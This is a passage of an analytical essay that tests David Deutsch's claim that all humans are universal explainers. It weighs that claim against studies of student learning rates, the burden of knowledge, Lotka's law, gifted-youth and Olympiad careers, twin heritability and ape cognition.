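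One proposed explanation for the similar learning rates is that students can often understand an example in more than one way. For instance, a student who is weak at subtracting negative numbers can use a number line. Languages offer fewer alternatives to memorising, and learning rates varied more in the language courses than in mathematics or science.

Other researchers have since repeated the result. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the same model to over 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. The gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles ranged from about 4% to 26% of the average rate. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the software they studied. They warn that the model is still very new. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* describes the same pattern among college chemistry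 students, whose starting levels varied widely but whose learning rates barely varied.

### Objections to the learning-rate studies

The students in each course had all met its prerequisites or were the right age for it, so the data leave out anyone who had given up on the subject years before. Koedinger also told The Hechinger Report that students probably learn at different speeds with pencil and paper, because some are better at checking their own work and seeking guidance. Working with pencil and paper is closer to a researcher's situation, because a researcher has no software offering hints.

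The skills were also small, and experts had already worked out how to separate them. The study measured how quickly students learned each skill, but not how quickly they could understand how hundreds of skills fit together.

Justin Skycak, who has taught calculus to 13- and 14-year-olds, makes a different objection in *Critique of Paper*. He imagines two students who hear the same explanation. One understands it almost at once, starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four problems. The other starts at 55% and needs 13 problems to reach 80%. The model gives them nearly the same learning rate, 0.08 and 0.09, because it counts everything they learned from the explanation as prior knowledge. The objection seems right. To separate prior knowledge from what students learned in the lecture, researchers would have to test them before the lecture as well as after it.

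Skycak also argues that the faster students learned twice as fast in log-odds, which would be too large a difference to call their learning rates similar. That figure appears to pair the slower learning rate with the lower starting level and the faster rate with the higher one, although the study ranked students separately on each. Among students with the same starting level, the faster ones learned between 14% and about 50% faster, depending on which of the published figures one uses.

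Skycak's best example is a boy he calls M, who prepared for an advanced calculus exam with an hour's conversation a week and about 400 problems. M got the top mark of 5. Five pupils in Skycak's accelerated class did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6. M had already spent three years talking about mathematics with Skycak every weekend, so he started ahead of them, and one case is weak evidence about people in general. But a head start alone doesn't easily explain why he scored higher after about a tenth as much practice.

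The most serious challenge is statistical. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets, in which some students had practised a skill a few times and others hundreds of times. Students generally improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line fitted to 300 attempts is much flatter than one fitted to the first five. Software that moves students on once they have mastered a skill also collects fewer attempts from fast learners. In one online course, the longest 16% of practice sequences contained 80% of the data.

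When Lee and colleagues kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. They also analysed short and long sequences separately in the nine datasets with enough of both. In seven of these, the estimates from short sequences imply that a student one standard deviation above average learned 1.3 to 3 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below average. The researchers do not regard the new estimates as the true ones, and they leave open how much students really differ.

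### What learning rates imply about universality

The Koedinger study still favours Deutsch's side. Nearly everyone improved with practice, and a student who lacked one piece of background could often use another. If some people lacked the capacity for algebra or physics, one would expect some students' scores to stay flat however much they practised. Koedinger and colleagues conclude that, with good conditions and enough practice, "anyone can learn anything they want", including advanced calculus.

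That claim goes well beyond the data. Improving from 65% to 80% on small skills in a course the student has qualified for is weak evidence about learning advanced calculus, and weaker evidence about learning theories that nobody yet knows how to teach. The study also compares people only with one another. If all people learn at nearly the same rate, that rate limits even exceptional people, and a machine that learned faster would be ahead of everyone.

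The study also did not measure how much students remembered years later. *Student Bite Size vs Curriculum Portion Size* cites experiments in which some people both learned faster and remembered for longer. Forgetting matters because it can make Carroll's time needed infinite. Suppose someone learns g new things a day and forgets a fraction d of what they know each day. Once they know g/d things, they forget as many as they learn and make no further progress. Skycak compares his slower students to programmers who lose 10% of their code every day, and M to one who loses less than 1%. If each learned ten things a day, a slower student would never know more than 100 things at once, while M could reach 1,000. These percentages are only a teacher's impression. People can keep notes and revise, but revision takes time, and notes help only if the reader still remembers enough to follow them.

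Even without forgetting, a modest difference in speed can determine who contributes to a field. If a subject takes a fast learner 10 years, someone three times slower needs 30 years, and someone ten times slower needs 100 and would die before finishing. The table assumes that each learner has 50 years for study and research together.

| Years the fast learner needs | Years left for the fast learner | Years left at a third of the speed | Years left at a tenth of the speed |
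|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 44 | 30 |
| 5 | 45 | 35 | 0 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | never finishes |
| 16 | 34 | 2 | never finishes |

In a young subject that takes the fast learner two years to learn, the person who is three times slower has nearly as long left for research. In a subject that takes the fast learner 16 years, the fast learner has 17 times as long left as the slower one. The two people are the same in every row, and only the amount they have to learn changes. Deutsch could accept the whole table and still say that both people have the same range.

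Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, thousands of times more text than a person could take in over a lifetime. Such models learn much less from each word than people do, but they process text so fast that training takes only months. Anyone with the finished model can then copy it in minutes, while each new human researcher has to start from nothing.

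### The burden of knowledge

If a subject takes longer to learn as it grows, scientists should now be starting their research later in life. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Jones (2009) argues that each generation of inventors has more to learn than the last. Inventors can respond by spending longer in education or specialising more narrowly. Either choice reduces what one person can do alone, and specialists need colleagues with the knowledge they lack.

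The economist Benjamin Jones studied a large set of records of individual inventors and found that, over time, inventors were older when they made their first invention, kept to narrower fields and worked in larger teams. Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) found that research teams grew too, with the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rising from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years.

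Jones reports that inventors in fields with more to learn were more specialised and worked more in teams but, less expectedly, were hardly any older at their first invention (abstract reproduced in Klein 2009, *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge*). People in harder fields seem to learn a smaller part of the field instead of studying for longer. A limited lifetime therefore mostly reduces how much of a field one person knows, and few people spend their whole career preparing.

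Other causes could produce some of these trends. Employers may demand more qualifications than the work requires, and email and cheap travel make it easier to work in teams. Jones also uses the burden of knowledge to explain why productivity growth did not speed up during the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously. Economists have other explanations for that too.

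Deutsch had answered this kind of argument in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). He accepted that the number of known facts and theories keeps growing, but argued that it is becoming easier for one person to understand everything that anyone understands. Deeper theories replace several shallower ones, so students no longer have to learn the old ones, just as nobody now needs to master arithmetic in Roman numerals.

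The history of physics offers some support for Deutsch's view. Jones and Bruce Weinberg (2011) studied the ages at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work. In physics, the share who had done it by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, while quantum mechanics was taking shape. The new theory made much of what older physicists knew less useful, and young people could reach the frontier quickly. The share later fell, which suggests that the burden of knowledge built up again once the theory was established. New theories do simplify knowledge, as Deutsch argues, but Jones's evidence suggests that in most fields knowledge has grown faster than they have simplified it.

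Knowing less about a field may sometimes help researchers do original work. *Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that research teams with a larger share of members who had never published before tended to write more disruptive papers, meaning that later authors cited them without citing the work they were based on. The pattern held for teams of every size. It's only a correlation, and the beginners may have had experienced colleagues to tell them what was already known. But it suggests that original work often requires only part of a field's knowledge.

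*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (July 2026) presents a mathematical model of the time researchers spend keeping up with colleagues. In the model, researchers at the frontier make discoveries, while any others who act must spend that time catching up. As the community grows, its members spend more of their time catching up, so each extra researcher speeds progress by less. With N researchers, the group at the frontier typically grows to about √N before someone makes the next advance. The rate of progress is therefore roughly proportional to √N, so quadrupling the number of researchers would only about double it. The model is too simple to predict how any real field behaves, but it shows that the burden of catching up can arise even when all researchers are equally able.

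### What a team can know

Division of labour allows people to achieve more together than one person could learn to do. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He argued that in such cases we must accept either that people can know things without having the evidence for them, or that only the community knows them. In 2015 the two teams that had discovered the Higgs boson published a measurement of its mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors.

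Which of these we choose makes little difference to what humanity can achieve. But Deutsch's thesis is about what a person can understand, and a team can reach a correct result that no member could fully explain. Deutsch could reply that any member could learn any other member's part. That may well be true of each part separately, but learning all of them could take several lifetimes.

Teams work best when the parts of a problem connect in only a few places. One physicist can build a detector and another can analyse its output without either knowing the details of the other's work, if they agree on what the numbers mean. When every part depends on the details of every other part, the members have to keep talking to one another, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950. At some point the members would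 spend all their time explaining things to one another, and a single mind that knew all the parts would have a large advantage.

Knowledge can also go unused because no one person knows all the relevant parts. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, have unusually thick blood. Apparently nobody had suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. A clinical trial published three years later found that fish oil helped some patients.

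The reasoning took two steps and any doctor could have followed it, but it had gone unnoticed because specialists in one subject rarely had time to read about the other. Swanson later developed software that searched for similar connections, which helped people partly overcome this limit. The software could only suggest which papers to compare, so somebody still had to read them and judge whether the connection made sense.

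## Records of mathematical and scientific achievement

Any doctor could have followed Swanson's reasoning about fish oil, but apparently only Swanson worked it out. Similarly, a small minority of researchers produce most of science's results. If all these people have the same range, as Deutsch believes, then minds with the same range can differ greatly in what they achieve.

### Lotka's law

In 1926 the American statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that chemists had listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and made a smaller count for physics. Coile (1977), in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*, states the pattern he found: the number of people who make n contributions is about 1/n² of the number who make one. For every 10,000 authors with a single paper, Lotka's law gives these numbers:

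| Papers per author (n) | Authors with n papers | Papers they wrote altogether |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 3,333 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

With the missing rows filled in, the table would contain about 16,400 authors, 61% of whom wrote only one paper. The most prolific chemist in Lotka's data wrote 346 papers. If the table ends at that number, the 6% of authors with ten or more papers wrote 56% of all papers.

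Lotka's law is only approximate. *Lotka's law* (Black, 2004) gives its general form as 1/nᵃ, where a is often nearly 2. *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law* (Smolinsky, 2015) fits Lotka's figures for 6,891 chemists better with a curve that falls faster at the high end. That curve gives fewer than half as many authors with 100 papers as the table does.

Some of the inequality comes from the way Lotka counted. He credited each paper only to its senior author, and someone who entered chemistry in 1915 had just two years to publish. Smolinsky suspects the law arises from mixing people who have careers of different lengths and work at different rates.

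### Thirteen-year-olds in the top 1%

Lotka's law describes the inequality without explaining it. Researchers can look for causes by testing people before their careers begin and tracking what they go on to do. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in the United States in the early 1970s, tested children of 13 or younger with the SAT, a university entrance test for 17- and 18-year-olds. A test meant for their own age could not have distinguished among the ablest children, because nearly all of them would have got top marks.

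Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe more than 2,300 participants who scored in the top 1% for their age. They divided them into quarters by combined mathematical and verbal score and compared their careers more than 25 years later. People in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5%. Even the bottom quarter did far better than the general population, in which fewer than 2% of people earn a doctorate and about 1% a patent. Similar differences remained when researchers controlled for education level and university standing. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which more ability stops mattering.

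They also report on 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44% earned a doctorate, 15% a patent and 7.5% tenure at a research-intensive university. In a similar group of 259 from a Duke University programme, the figures were 37%, 9% and 4.3%. In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) found that 4.1% of two less exclusive SMPY cohorts had earned tenure at a major research university by midlife. The groups differ in age, so this comparison is rough.

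These are impressive careers, but more than half of the 320 never earned a doctorate, and three-quarters had no peer-reviewed publication. A very high score at 13 isn't enough to make someone a researcher. The score also doesn't measure inborn ability alone, because by 13 a child has had years of schooling and family life.

### Contestants in the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a similar test in one subject, across many countries. Each country sends up to six secondary-school students, who attempt six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42, and about 22% later earned a doctorate in mathematics.

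Among contestants from the same country, after adjusting for the year, each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, as people with doctorates from ten leading mathematics departments. Only about 0.2% of the contestants, roughly ten people, won one, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

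Contestants from poor countries achieved less than equally high scorers from rich ones. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate and about half as likely to earn one at a leading department. Agarwal and Gaule report that they produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. (These figures are differences in logarithms. As ordinary percentages, they come to about 29% and 43%.)

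Poor universities and a need to earn money are obvious explanations, but Agarwal and Gaule mention others. Students in poor countries may care less about mathematics itself and more about using the contest to get into a good university. They may also train harder for the contest, in which case the same score would indicate less talent. Agarwal and Gaule doubt this last explanation because rich countries presumably offer better training.

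The comparison also leaves out anyone who never reached the Olympiad, including students who could have won gold but never heard of the contest. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but won 64% of the gold medals.

### Papers, prizes and understanding

None of these figures directly measures what anyone can understand. Journals and prize committees reward the person who makes a discovery first. If two mathematicians independently prove the same theorem a year apart, they understand the same thing, but usually only one gets the credit. Following a discovery is also much easier than making it, which is why many teenagers can learn the calculus that Newton and Leibniz developed.

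Counting papers has further problems. The Higgs boson paper has about 5,000 authors, and each can list it as a publication. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in three papers posted online. He would rank below many little-known mathematicians by number of papers.

Olympiad scores come closer to measuring understanding, because everyone faces the same problems. But contestants have only nine hours over two days. A contestant with a low score might still have been able to solve the problems in a month, or follow the solutions in an afternoon.

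The records are still relevant to Deutsch's thesis, because a universal explainer is supposed to be able to create explanations as well as understand them. They show how many people create important explanations within a working life. They cannot show whether someone who never found a theorem just needed more time, and the same is true of the data on Carroll's failing pupils.

### Small advantages that multiply

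People can differ greatly in output without differing greatly in any one ability. The physicist William Shockley, who shared the 1956 Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for promoting eugenics, argued this in a 1957 paper on research laboratories. He had found that the number of papers each person published followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers follow a bell curve and the numbers themselves have a long tail of very productive people.

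One of his explanations was that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish anything. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, lists eight. The researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper to a journal, and persist with any changes the journal wants. If pᵢ is the chance of clearing hurdle i, then:

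output is proportional to p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈

Someone who clears each of eight hurdles half the time will finish one project in 256. Someone who is 50% better at each hurdle, and so clears it three-quarters of the time, will finish about one in ten. The second person therefore finishes about 26 times as many projects (1.5⁸). The same arithmetic gives the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning without an error.

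Few people are 50% better than their colleagues at everything, but output varies widely even when the abilities involved are unrelated. Suppose that, in each of the eight abilities, a researcher near the top of the profession is three times as good as one near the bottom. If the abilities vary independently and each follows a lognormal distribution, a researcher equally near the top in total output will produce about 22 times as much as one near the bottom. This ratio is 3 to the power √8, because the spread on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of abilities. If the same people tend to be good at everything, the ratio is larger, up to 3⁸, or 6,561.

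Only the first few hurdles depend much on understanding the subject. The later ones depend on writing, judgement and a willingness to face rejection. In Shockley's model, two people could therefore understand their field about equally well and still differ enormously in how much they publish.

Shockley's model explains the shape of the distribution, but that is weak evidence that his list of hurdles is right. Readers of the blog post also point out that people who are bad at one stage can work with someone who is good at it. This makes the model less bleak for individuals than it looks, though finding the right partner may be another hurdle.

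The same arithmetic applies to machines. A machine modestly better than people at each stage of research would get far more done. But if it were much worse at one stage, such as choosing a good problem, it could lose most of that advantage unless people did that stage for it.

### Head starts, luck, opportunity and interest

Output could be very unequal even if everybody were equally able. The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency of recognized scientists to receive more recognition. The economist Herbert Simon had modeled a similar process in 1955, with authors who differ only in their publication histories. If one paper in four comes from a newcomer, and existing authors write the rest with probabilities proportional to how many papers they already have, then in the long run 57% of authors will have exactly one paper and a few will have hundreds, much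 as Lotka found.

Early advantages also affect real careers. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won an early grant with others who had narrowly missed it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, but over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding. Agarwal and Gaule note in their online appendix that a high Olympiad score might also raise a student's confidence or help with admission to a better university, though they say they cannot test this directly.

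Test scores at 13 predict who will later publish. A head start in publishing cannot explain this, because the children had not started publishing when they took the tests. Either the scores reflect real differences in ability, or the head start began in childhood.

Pure chance explains much less of the inequality in numbers of papers. If every chemist had written at the same average rate of four papers a decade, only about one in 100 million would have reached 20. Under Lotka's law, about 3% reach 20. Luck seems to matter more for which papers become famous. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016) found that a scientist's most cited paper is about equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their publications.

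There is strong evidence that opportunity matters. Agarwal and Gaule cite work by Alex Bell and colleagues, who found that American children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. These comparisons include children of all abilities, which may be one reason the gaps are much larger than those between Olympiad contestants.

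Interest is harder to measure, but it probably explains why many gifted people never did research. Researchers also tested the spatial ability of 563 SMPY participants, such as how well they could picture and rotate shapes. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Their mathematical, verbal and spatial scores together accounted for only 18% of the variation in which kind of creative work they had done. Lubinski and Benbow report that knowing people's interests improves predictions of their choices beyond ability scores alone, and that enough of the right schooling makes an outstanding career more likely.

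These causes can all operate at once. Lotka's table cannot separate them, because Shockley's model of unequal people and Simon's model of equal people both produce a long tail of prolific authors.

### Patel and Deutsch on literacy, twins and motivation

In the 2022 interview, Patel asked Deutsch whether a village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing, a field that Deutsch helped to found. Patel said that between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level in a national survey of adult literacy, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. If they could not learn quantum computing, he said, the theory of universal explainers seemed to fail.

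Deutsch answered that some people have brain damage so severe that they cannot do even what apes can do, and that helping them would mean repairing their hardware. But if the figure was 24% of the population, he said, the cause was definitely software, meaning the ideas, habits and wants a person has acquired. He gave the example of his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, though nothing about his brain prevents him. When Deutsch's own relatives had to migrate a couple of generations ago, they quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak.

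Patel found it mysterious that people who chose not to acquire these skills would also choose worse-paid jobs and lower test scores. He thought it simpler that they had less cognitive power. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the answer. He said that in a society that required Mandarin for most good jobs, Hall would end up in the bad ones, and people there might wrongly blame his brain. Similarly, someone who thinks in terms of pride, manliness and fear would have to learn much of a new culture, as well as a new language, before they could understand quantum computers.

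Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody had measured, such as how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If that depended on some aspect of the child's appearance, identical twins would get similar treatment in different homes. He added that correlations are everywhere. Patel objected that parents would have to respond reliably to a trait that researchers had failed to identify. Deutsch replied that parents take in a huge amount of information about their children, mostly without being aware of it.

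The literacy figures are weaker evidence than Patel suggested. Irwin Kirsch and colleagues wrote in the survey's own report (1993) that many people at the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip. About a quarter of the group were immigrants who may have been just learning English, a third were 65 or older, and 62% had not finished secondary school. These facts fit Deutsch's explanation quite well. His theory can also explain why the same people do badly on several tests and in the job market, because poor reading alone would hold them back in all of them.

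The twins are harder for Deutsch to explain. Coincidental correlations usually disappear in new data, but researchers in several countries have found that separated twins have similar IQs. The Mandarin example shows how a person with a normal brain can lack a skill, but not why two people who grew up apart should have such similar levels of skill.

Patel also argued, in the summary of a January 2022 essay titled *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, that the universal explainer hypothesis must be wrong because it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid. But a claim about the range of things people can explain doesn't have to account for every difference between people, just as Turing's theorem doesn't have to account for why some computers are slow.

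### What heritability and schooling show

The heritability of a trait is the share of the differences within a population that comes from genetic differences. If separated identical twins grew up in unrelated environments, the correlation between them would directly estimate heritability, so a correlation of 0.8 would mean a heritability of 80%. Other methods often give lower figures, especially for children. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins and estimated the heritability of general cognitive ability at 41% at age nine and 66% at age seventeen.

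In his dialogue with Deutsch, hosted by Walker, Pinker suggested a reason for this rise. Children live in whatever environment their parents provide, while older people choose their own. Someone who finds reading easy may spend more time in libraries and stay at school longer. A small genetic difference can then lead to a large difference in experience, and heritability counts the whole result as genetic.

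High heritability therefore doesn't show that some people have better hardware. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks gave the example of a country that refuses to let red-haired children go to school. Its illiteracy would be partly heritable, because genes cause red hair, even though nothing would be wrong with the children's brains. Deutsch told Walker that good looks could have a similar effect, and Pinker agreed that heritability doesn't show how genes produce a difference. Deutsch had also told Patel that genes can supply software, which a person may later change.

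Nancy Segal (2013) looked for the kind of effect that Deutsch proposed by giving personality tests to 23 pairs of unrelated people who looked alike. If people's looks determined how others treated them, and this treatment shaped their personalities, the pairs should have had similar personalities, but they were hardly more alike than strangers. The study was small and did not measure IQ, but it makes appearance a less likely explanation of why twins are so similar.

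Studies of DNA suggest that both genes and family circumstances affect how long people stay in education. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) used data from three million people to build a genetic score that accounts for 12% to 16% of the variation in years of education. Roughly half of this association seems to reflect factors such as family background rather than the direct effects of a person's own genes.

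Schooling also raises IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education adds between one and five points. The studies used methods that help separate cause from correlation, such as comparing people schooled before and after a change in the school-leaving age. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

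Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant (2025) compared the schooling of separated twins in published cases. Twins with similar educations differed by about 6 IQ points on average, while those with very different educations differed by about 15, which is close to the average gap between two strangers. The second group had only about ten pairs, so its exact figure is unreliable. But the result suggests that IQ correlations in studies of separated twins are so high partly because most of the twins went to similar schools.

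In his dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch's preferred explanation was creativity, which he thinks people wrongly leave out when they divide behaviour between genes and environment. He gave the example of the tennis player Michael Chang, who was short for a professional and might have become so good by putting more thought into his game to compensate. Identical twins who grow up together differ in many ways, and Pinker said that their correlation on many traits is only about 0.5. Creativity could account for some of those differences, but it cannot explain why separated twins are so similar.

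Patel seems right that genetic differences contribute to differences in intellectual achievement, and Deutsch's unidentified trait is not a convincing alternative. But Deutsch is right that the evidence does not show these differences to be fixed or to lie in the hardware. Measured differences in the brain do not settle this either. Patel mentioned a correlation of 0.3 between skull size and IQ, but that accounts for only 9% of the variation. Even a real effect of brain size could come from slightly better memory or speed, which would leave range unchanged.

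A difference in software can still be very hard to remove. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats, allows about 2,200 hours of classes for an English speaker to reach a professional level in Mandarin. At an hour a day, that is six years. Hall could do it, but Deutsch himself predicts that he never will. Mandarin also has experienced teachers and plenty of textbooks. An adult who left school early and wants to reach the frontier of quantum computing has far more to learn, and may have to earn a living at the same time.

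The difference is still real if motivation explains it. Interests that last for decades limit what a person learns as much as a poor memory does, and people cannot just decide to find something interesting. Offering a prize would not be a fair test of Deutsch's theory. Hall would fail a Mandarin exam tomorrow however much money was at stake, because he would have needed to start wanting to pass it years earlier.

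### Equal range and unequal records

If Deutsch is right that nearly every adult is a universal explainer, then universality is compatible with very large differences in achievement. On his view, the chemists in Lotka's data could all understand the same things in principle, yet one published 346 papers in a decade when most published one. Deutsch can attribute the whole difference to ideas, wants and circumstances.

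The records do not disprove universality, however. They include many people who did not make a discovery, but nobody who failed to understand one despite having unlimited time, good teaching and a strong desire to learn. They do not prove universality either, because people who differ in what they are able to understand could produce the same counts.

These records also give little evidence of how far ahead a machine could get. Publishing a hundred times as many papers doesn't mean understanding a hundred times as much, and whether the differences among people come close to the gap between apes and humans depends on what people can learn from one another. A chemist who has published one paper could presumably read most of the other 346 and use the results.

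## Comparisons of apes, humans and the spread among humans

No ape can read a chemistry paper, and psychologists still disagree about why. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, write that the uniqueness of human thought "remains poorly understood". Critics of Deutsch compare a possible gap between humans and machines to the ape–human gap, so it matters what the ape–human gap consists of. If apes simply have less of what people have, a machine could have much more of it than people do. But if people have something that apes lack altogether, there may be nothing further for a machine to have.

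### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and the orangutans in an Indonesian care centre. None of the participants had seen the tasks before, and each spent three to five hours on them over several days.

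Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach food. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right, and the orangutans 59%. But 74% of the chimpanzees used the stick successfully, compared with 23% of the children. The social tasks involved communicating, learning by watching, and working out what someone was trying to do. The children averaged 74% on these, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

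The largest difference was in social learning. Participants watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it themselves. Children succeeded 86% of the time, chimpanzees 10% and orangutans 7%. However, each participant had only three of these trials. Excluding them would reduce the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks from 38 percentage points to 20.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children start out with special skills for learning from other people, rather than with more general intelligence than apes, and that these skills later give them their other abilities. Children also did better than apes at inferring hidden causes, such as working out from a noise which container held a reward. The researchers therefore mention the possibility that people may be unusually good at reasoning about things they cannot see, including other people's thoughts.

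One objection is that the demonstrators were human, so the apes had to learn from another species. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies had found no sign that this mattered much. A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half. Children's reasoning improves greatly after that age, so equal scores tell us little about adults. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens do about as well as apes on tests of this kind. These tasks probably measure little of what lets adult humans do physics.

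The children's social skills may come from early helplessness rather than better mental equipment, according to a proposal discussed in Moore (2025), *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*. A young chimpanzee can go off and explore, but a human baby is alert for months before it can move around, so it watches the people looking after it. On this account, learning to crawl late helped make humans good at learning from one another.

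### Chimpanzees that remember numbers

Chimpanzees once seemed to beat people at a test of working memory. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A random guess would be right once in 120 tries. A young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was right about 79% of the time even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the time grew shorter, and none came close to Ayumu at 210 milliseconds.

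The students had a single session of 50 trials, while Ayumu had ten sessions after long training on similar tasks. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. *The Chimp Challenge*, which put a version of the task online, also found that people can do better than the original study suggested. Ayumu's performance is still impressive, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

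Other experiments suggest that chimpanzees have a somewhat smaller working memory than humans. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, put it at about two items, compared with Miller's seven for humans, and say that chimpanzees perform like children of four or five. With Cowan's figure of four for humans, the human advantage is only about twofold, and even that may be an overestimate. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* describes a study in which chimpanzees did fairly well but, unlike people, did not use search strategies to make the task easier. According to Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, they performed like seven-year-old children.

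By any of these estimates, the two species differ far less in working memory than in what they achieve. If working memory is the cause, something must greatly multiply its effect.

### More capacity or a different kind of mind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a quantitative difference in information capacity can explain the whole gap between humans and other animals. They define information capacity as how much information a mind can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They reject theories based on one special human ability, such as grammar or an understanding of other minds, because animals show every proposed ability to at least a small degree.

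Some of their evidence comes from very simple learning tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed about 2,200 trials to reach 90% accuracy on this task, children aged three to five about 200, and six-year-olds about 100.

They also describe a child and a bonobo who both learned from early infancy to form sentences on a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he could say. He could put a ball on some pine needles when asked, but he struggled with requests to act on two objects at once, such as giving someone the peas and the sweet potatoes.

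The bonobo's lack of progress could reflect either a hard limit or very slow learning. In the odd-one-out task, chimpanzees needed 23 times as many trials as six-year-olds. If apes learned language 23 times as slowly as children do, a bonobo would progress as much in nine months as a child does in 12 days, and over a 50-year life an ape would get about as far as a child does in two years. Nobody knows whether that ratio applies to language, but language-trained apes do end up at roughly the level of a two- or three-year-old.

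Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a small increase in capacity could produce a new kind of ability. Someone who can hold only three items in mind cannot notice that AB repeats in the sequence ABAB, because the repetition appears only with the fourth item. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses the same example.

According to a theorem from complexity theory, a computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log(n)) with input length n can recognise only the patterns that a finite automaton can. With more memory, it can handle the nested structures found in human grammar. The theorem is a useful illustration, but it doesn't apply directly to brains, since unaided apes and humans are both finite automata.

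Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accept that animals can learn about relations they perceive, but argue that only people can compare relations between things that look nothing alike, such as a bird's relation to its nest and a dog's to its doghouse, or explain events by unobservable causes.

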